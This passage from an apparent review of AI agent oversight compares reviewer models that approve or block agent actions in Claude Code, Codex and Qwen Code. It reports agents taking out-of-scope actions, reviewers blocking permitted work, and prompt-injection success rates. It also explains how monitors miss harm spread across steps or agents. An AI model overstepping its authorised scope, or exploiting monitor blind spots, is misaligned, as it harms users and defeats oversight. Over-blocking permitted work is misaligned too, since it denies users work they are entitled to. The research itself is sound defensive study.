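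Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request. The sentence specified whose objects the agent could change, in which environment and for which project or, for branches, which ones were protected. They resubmitted the recorded actions to the same reviewing models.

| Original request → scope stated | Out-of-scope actions allowed (%) | Permitted actions blocked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67 → 8 | 42 → 2 |
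| Codex | 92 → 20–26 | 10 → 3 |
| Qwen Code | 80 → 20 | 29 → 2 |

A stronger reviewing model did not help in the same way. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 of 35. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer the second-pass requests, which Claude Code treats as a block. Claude Code's false rejects rose from 23 to 134 on a separate set of 224 permitted actions.

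Stating the scope also changed what the agents did. In a rerun of all the tasks with the extra sentence, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex, and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code.

The added sentences came from the answer key, so they were always complete and correct. A real user who forgets to mention ownership in the request could easily forget it in a scope statement too. Yang and colleagues did not test incomplete scope statements.

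When the scope is unclear, a reviewing model could block the action so that the agent has to ask, even if no stated rule forbids it. Anthropic instructs its reviewing model to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user approves it, so at least some of these misses went against its instructions. Anthropic says that auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. This makes the agent more likely to guess.

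Even when a rule is stated, an assessor can let other considerations override it. Codex's reviewing model rates both how well the user authorised an action and how risky it is. In one run with the scope stated, it gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low authorisation rating. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually noting that the effects were small or reversible.

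Formal monitors can only enforce the rules someone wrote, and test suites have similar gaps. Dantas and colleagues compared seven verification and enforcement systems. Most addressed the order of actions and the safety of tool calls, but only Agent-C even partly addressed whether the credentials an agent supplies are genuine. A monitor without a rule for checking credentials would have allowed the agent's lookup of "John Doe" in the Verifier Tax experiment.

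### Facts the assessor cannot see

A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number. If the user has said "only my jobs", the reviewing model receives that rule but cannot apply it without knowing who owns the job. The owner may appear only in the output of an earlier lookup, which the reviewing models in Claude Code and Qwen Code do not receive.

Yang and colleagues measured how much this matters by giving nine models the same 143 out-of-scope actions with different amounts of information.

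| Out-of-scope actions allowed (%) | Original request | Scope stated |
|---|---|---|
| Request and tool calls only | 58 | 9 |
| Tool outputs added | 62 | 2 |
| Tool outputs and current details of each target added | 59 | 1 |

The extra facts did not reduce misses overall without the rule, but with it they removed most of the remaining ones. The effect was largest for job cancellations, where the miss rate with the scope stated fell from 60% to 4% once the models could read the tool outputs.

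Anthropic withholds tool outputs from auto mode's reviewer because they may contain hostile instructions. In August 2026, it reported a test it had commissioned of such attacks. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's Auto-review, whose reviewer sees tool outputs. This is weak evidence for withholding them, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even without a reviewer. Auto-review also cut the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%, so a reviewer that reads tool outputs can apparently still stop many attacks.

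As a compromise, a developer can give the reviewing model only selected facts from a source the developer trusts. Anthropic now lets developers attach a short script to a tool, and the script adds a note for the reviewing model after each call. Such a script could look up a job's owner and report only that. It can't supply a fact that no system records, such as whether an airline customer who claims to be ill really is.

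### The argument over guaranteed safety

Guaranteed safe AI is a research programme that tries to deal with missing rules and missing facts together, by modelling the surroundings in which the AI acts. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define it by three components:

- A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
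- A verifier produces a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

Soteria has small versions of all three: its tool contracts are the world model, its policy formulas are the specification, and Dafny is the verifier. Its guarantee covers bookings and records, but not the consequences for passengers, such as missing a funeral because the agent cancelled the wrong flight.

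A world model can be incomplete, but Dalrymple and colleagues require it to cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to overestimate what could happen. In the airline case, a cautious model could allow for the passenger boarding at any moment. A plan that checks the booking and then cancels it in a separate step would fail verification, while a plan that does both in one database operation could pass.

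The same caution can make useful guarantees impossible. If the model allows for customers who lie about being ill, no plan that relies on their word can guarantee that only ill customers receive health refunds. The airline would have to require a doctor's note, which could also be false, or settle for the weaker rule that customers must claim to be ill.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete symbolic rules. Even with such rules, he argues, it would be hard to get data about the starting conditions that is accurate enough to prove strong guarantees about the real world. The same objection applies at least as strongly to social effects, such as whether a message will persuade someone to do something dangerous.

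A proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from a model of how a disease spreads, but not that the disease spreads that way. Defenders of formal methods reply that engineers can design systems to be easier to verify, and that AI can take over much of the proving. The second reply is much stronger now than it was in 2024, since AI agents have written Lean proofs of millions of lines within weeks. This makes proofs easier to produce, but it doesn't make world models more accurate.

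Some defenders also cite Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that if a safety property holds in every situation consistent with a set of axioms, it can be proved from those axioms. The theorem doesn't address Dickson's doubt that anyone can write axioms that describe the world well enough.

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) supports formal verification as part of a portfolio of methods but thinks many papers substantially overclaim. That seems right for runtime control, where the strongest results so far come from narrow systems whose relevant facts are already in a database.

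Work on broader world models is at an early stage. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety as a priority, but acknowledges that sound abstractions of physical laws "remain challenging to construct". It also suggests applying guarantees to only some modules of a system. For example, a physicist could write a program to steer a rocket but not one that captures exactly how they recognise their mother, so the steering program could be verified even if the image recognition could not.

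*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn their world models from experience while building a simpler symbolic version that a verifier can analyse. It cites separate results for parts of this idea, such as learned models with a measurable error, but presents the whole as a vision. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, warns that accurate predictions alone don't make a world model safe, because errors can also enter through observations, memory, planning or later updates.

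### Why no checker can judge every program

An accurate world model would still leave a mathematical limit on what a verifier can decide. Suppose a checker could examine any program and always determine correctly whether it would ever delete a protected file. For any program P, someone could write a program Q that does two things:

1. Simulate P, without letting it touch any real files.
2. If the simulation ends, delete the protected file.

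Q deletes the file exactly when P eventually stops. The checker could therefore determine whether any program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Rice's theorem generalises the result to every property of a program's input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack. (A real computer has finite memory, so the problem is solvable in principle, but the number of possible states is usually far too large to search.)

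The theorem means that no checker can reach a correct verdict on every program, though it may still be possible to prove that a particular program is safe. Because of this limit, a sound verifier such as Dafny sometimes fails to verify a correct program.

A monitor avoids the problem when it checks an action with a fixed meaning, such as cancelling reservation A, but not when the action is running a Python script, because the monitor then has to predict what an arbitrary program will do.

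Another way around the limit is to restrict the language agents use to express their plans. Dantas and colleagues describe AgentProof, which represents an agent's workflow as a finite graph of steps and compares it with a policy. If the policy is an automaton, AgentProof only has to check each combination of a step and an automaton state. The cancellation rule for one reservation has three states, so a workflow with 5,000 steps has at most 15,000 combinations. AgentProof checks graphs of that size in under a second. In a set of 18 workflows, it found structural defects in 27%, and 55% failed a policy on human approval.

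The drawback is that the developer has to specify the workflow in advance, while most deployed agents decide what to do next based on what they find. Soteria partly avoids this problem by having the model write a new plan each time the customer replies and verifying each plan separately.

### Harm across many steps or several agents

Suppose an agent can spend up to 50 units at a time without approval, and it makes ten purchases of 40. A monitor that judges each purchase separately allows all of them. One that keeps a running total can stop the agent, but only if someone has set a limit on the total.

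When several agents work together, each monitor may see only part of what matters. For example, one agent might be allowed to read salary records and message other agents, and another to email customers. If the first sends the second a salary figure without saying what it is, and the second includes it in an email to a customer, neither agent has broken its own rules.

Claude Code has a partial safeguard for agents that delegate work to other agents. Any task the first agent delegates would appear authorised inside the second agent's session, because the first agent's instructions look like the user's there. So Anthropic has the reviewing model check the task before delegation, when it can still compare the task with the user's request. The second agent's actions then go through the same process as the first agent's, so its ordinary project edits also skip review. When the second agent finishes,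 the reviewing model examines its work as a whole before the first agent reads the report. If the reviewing model finds a problem, the first agent still receives the report, with a warning attached.

Verifying a long plan in advance is harder than monitoring it. Dantas and colleagues find that existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, while software repair can take hundreds. If each step has three possible outcomes, five steps can produce 243 sequences and 30 steps about 200 trillion. Model checkers can often limit this growth by merging sequences that lead to the same state. The range of 5 to 30 seems to rest on a single study, so it describes what researchers have tried rather than a fixed limit.

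A runtime monitor avoids this growth because it only updates its automaton after each action. But it cannot check actions that the agent hasn't proposed yet, so it may not detect that the agent is heading for a state in which every available action breaks a rule.

Adding agents multiplies the possibilities again, so ten agents with 20 possible states each have about 10 trillion combined states. Determining what a group of agents could bring about by working together is harder still. When agents can't see one another's internal state but remember everything they have observed, no algorithm can answer this in general. This is a worst-case result, and a small system with a simple protocol may still be easy to check. Both multi-agent verification studies in the review treat the system as a single automaton, which avoids the question.

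### How certain the published figures are

Dantas and colleagues also graded the evidence for nine principal claims from the 38 studies they reviewed. They adapted GRADE, a scale from medical research. Each claim starts at "High" and drops one level for each of these problems:

- weak methods, such as testing only one family of models
- conflicting results
- a narrow or artificial setting
- too little data, such as a single study

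Seven of the nine claims were rated "Very Low", meaning that the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the published one. These include the claims about runtime monitors' perfect compliance in closed domains, ProbGuard's early warnings and the Verifier Tax. The other two were rated "Moderate". One is that no agent scored above 60% on a broad safety benchmark, and the other is that models translate ordinary language into well-formed temporal logic more than 90% of the time. A well-formed formula can still have the wrong meaning, so neither of these claims shows that verification works.

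These grades are generous by medical standards. GRADE normally starts observational studies two levels lower, at "Low". Starting there would put all nine claims at "Very Low". One of the seven claims, about how rarely models write correct planning files, is already outdated.

One person did the review's original screening, and a later check by three people found ten relevant papers that the original search had missed. The main search ended in May 2026, so it also missed most experiments from later this year.

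Dantas and colleagues propose that benchmarks report three measures for each system: the share of relevant safety properties that its specification language can express, the safe success rate, and the delay that checking adds. A developer could then set a minimum share and a maximum delay, and choose the system with the highest safe success rate within those limits. None of the 38 studies reports all three measures consistently enough to apply this rule.
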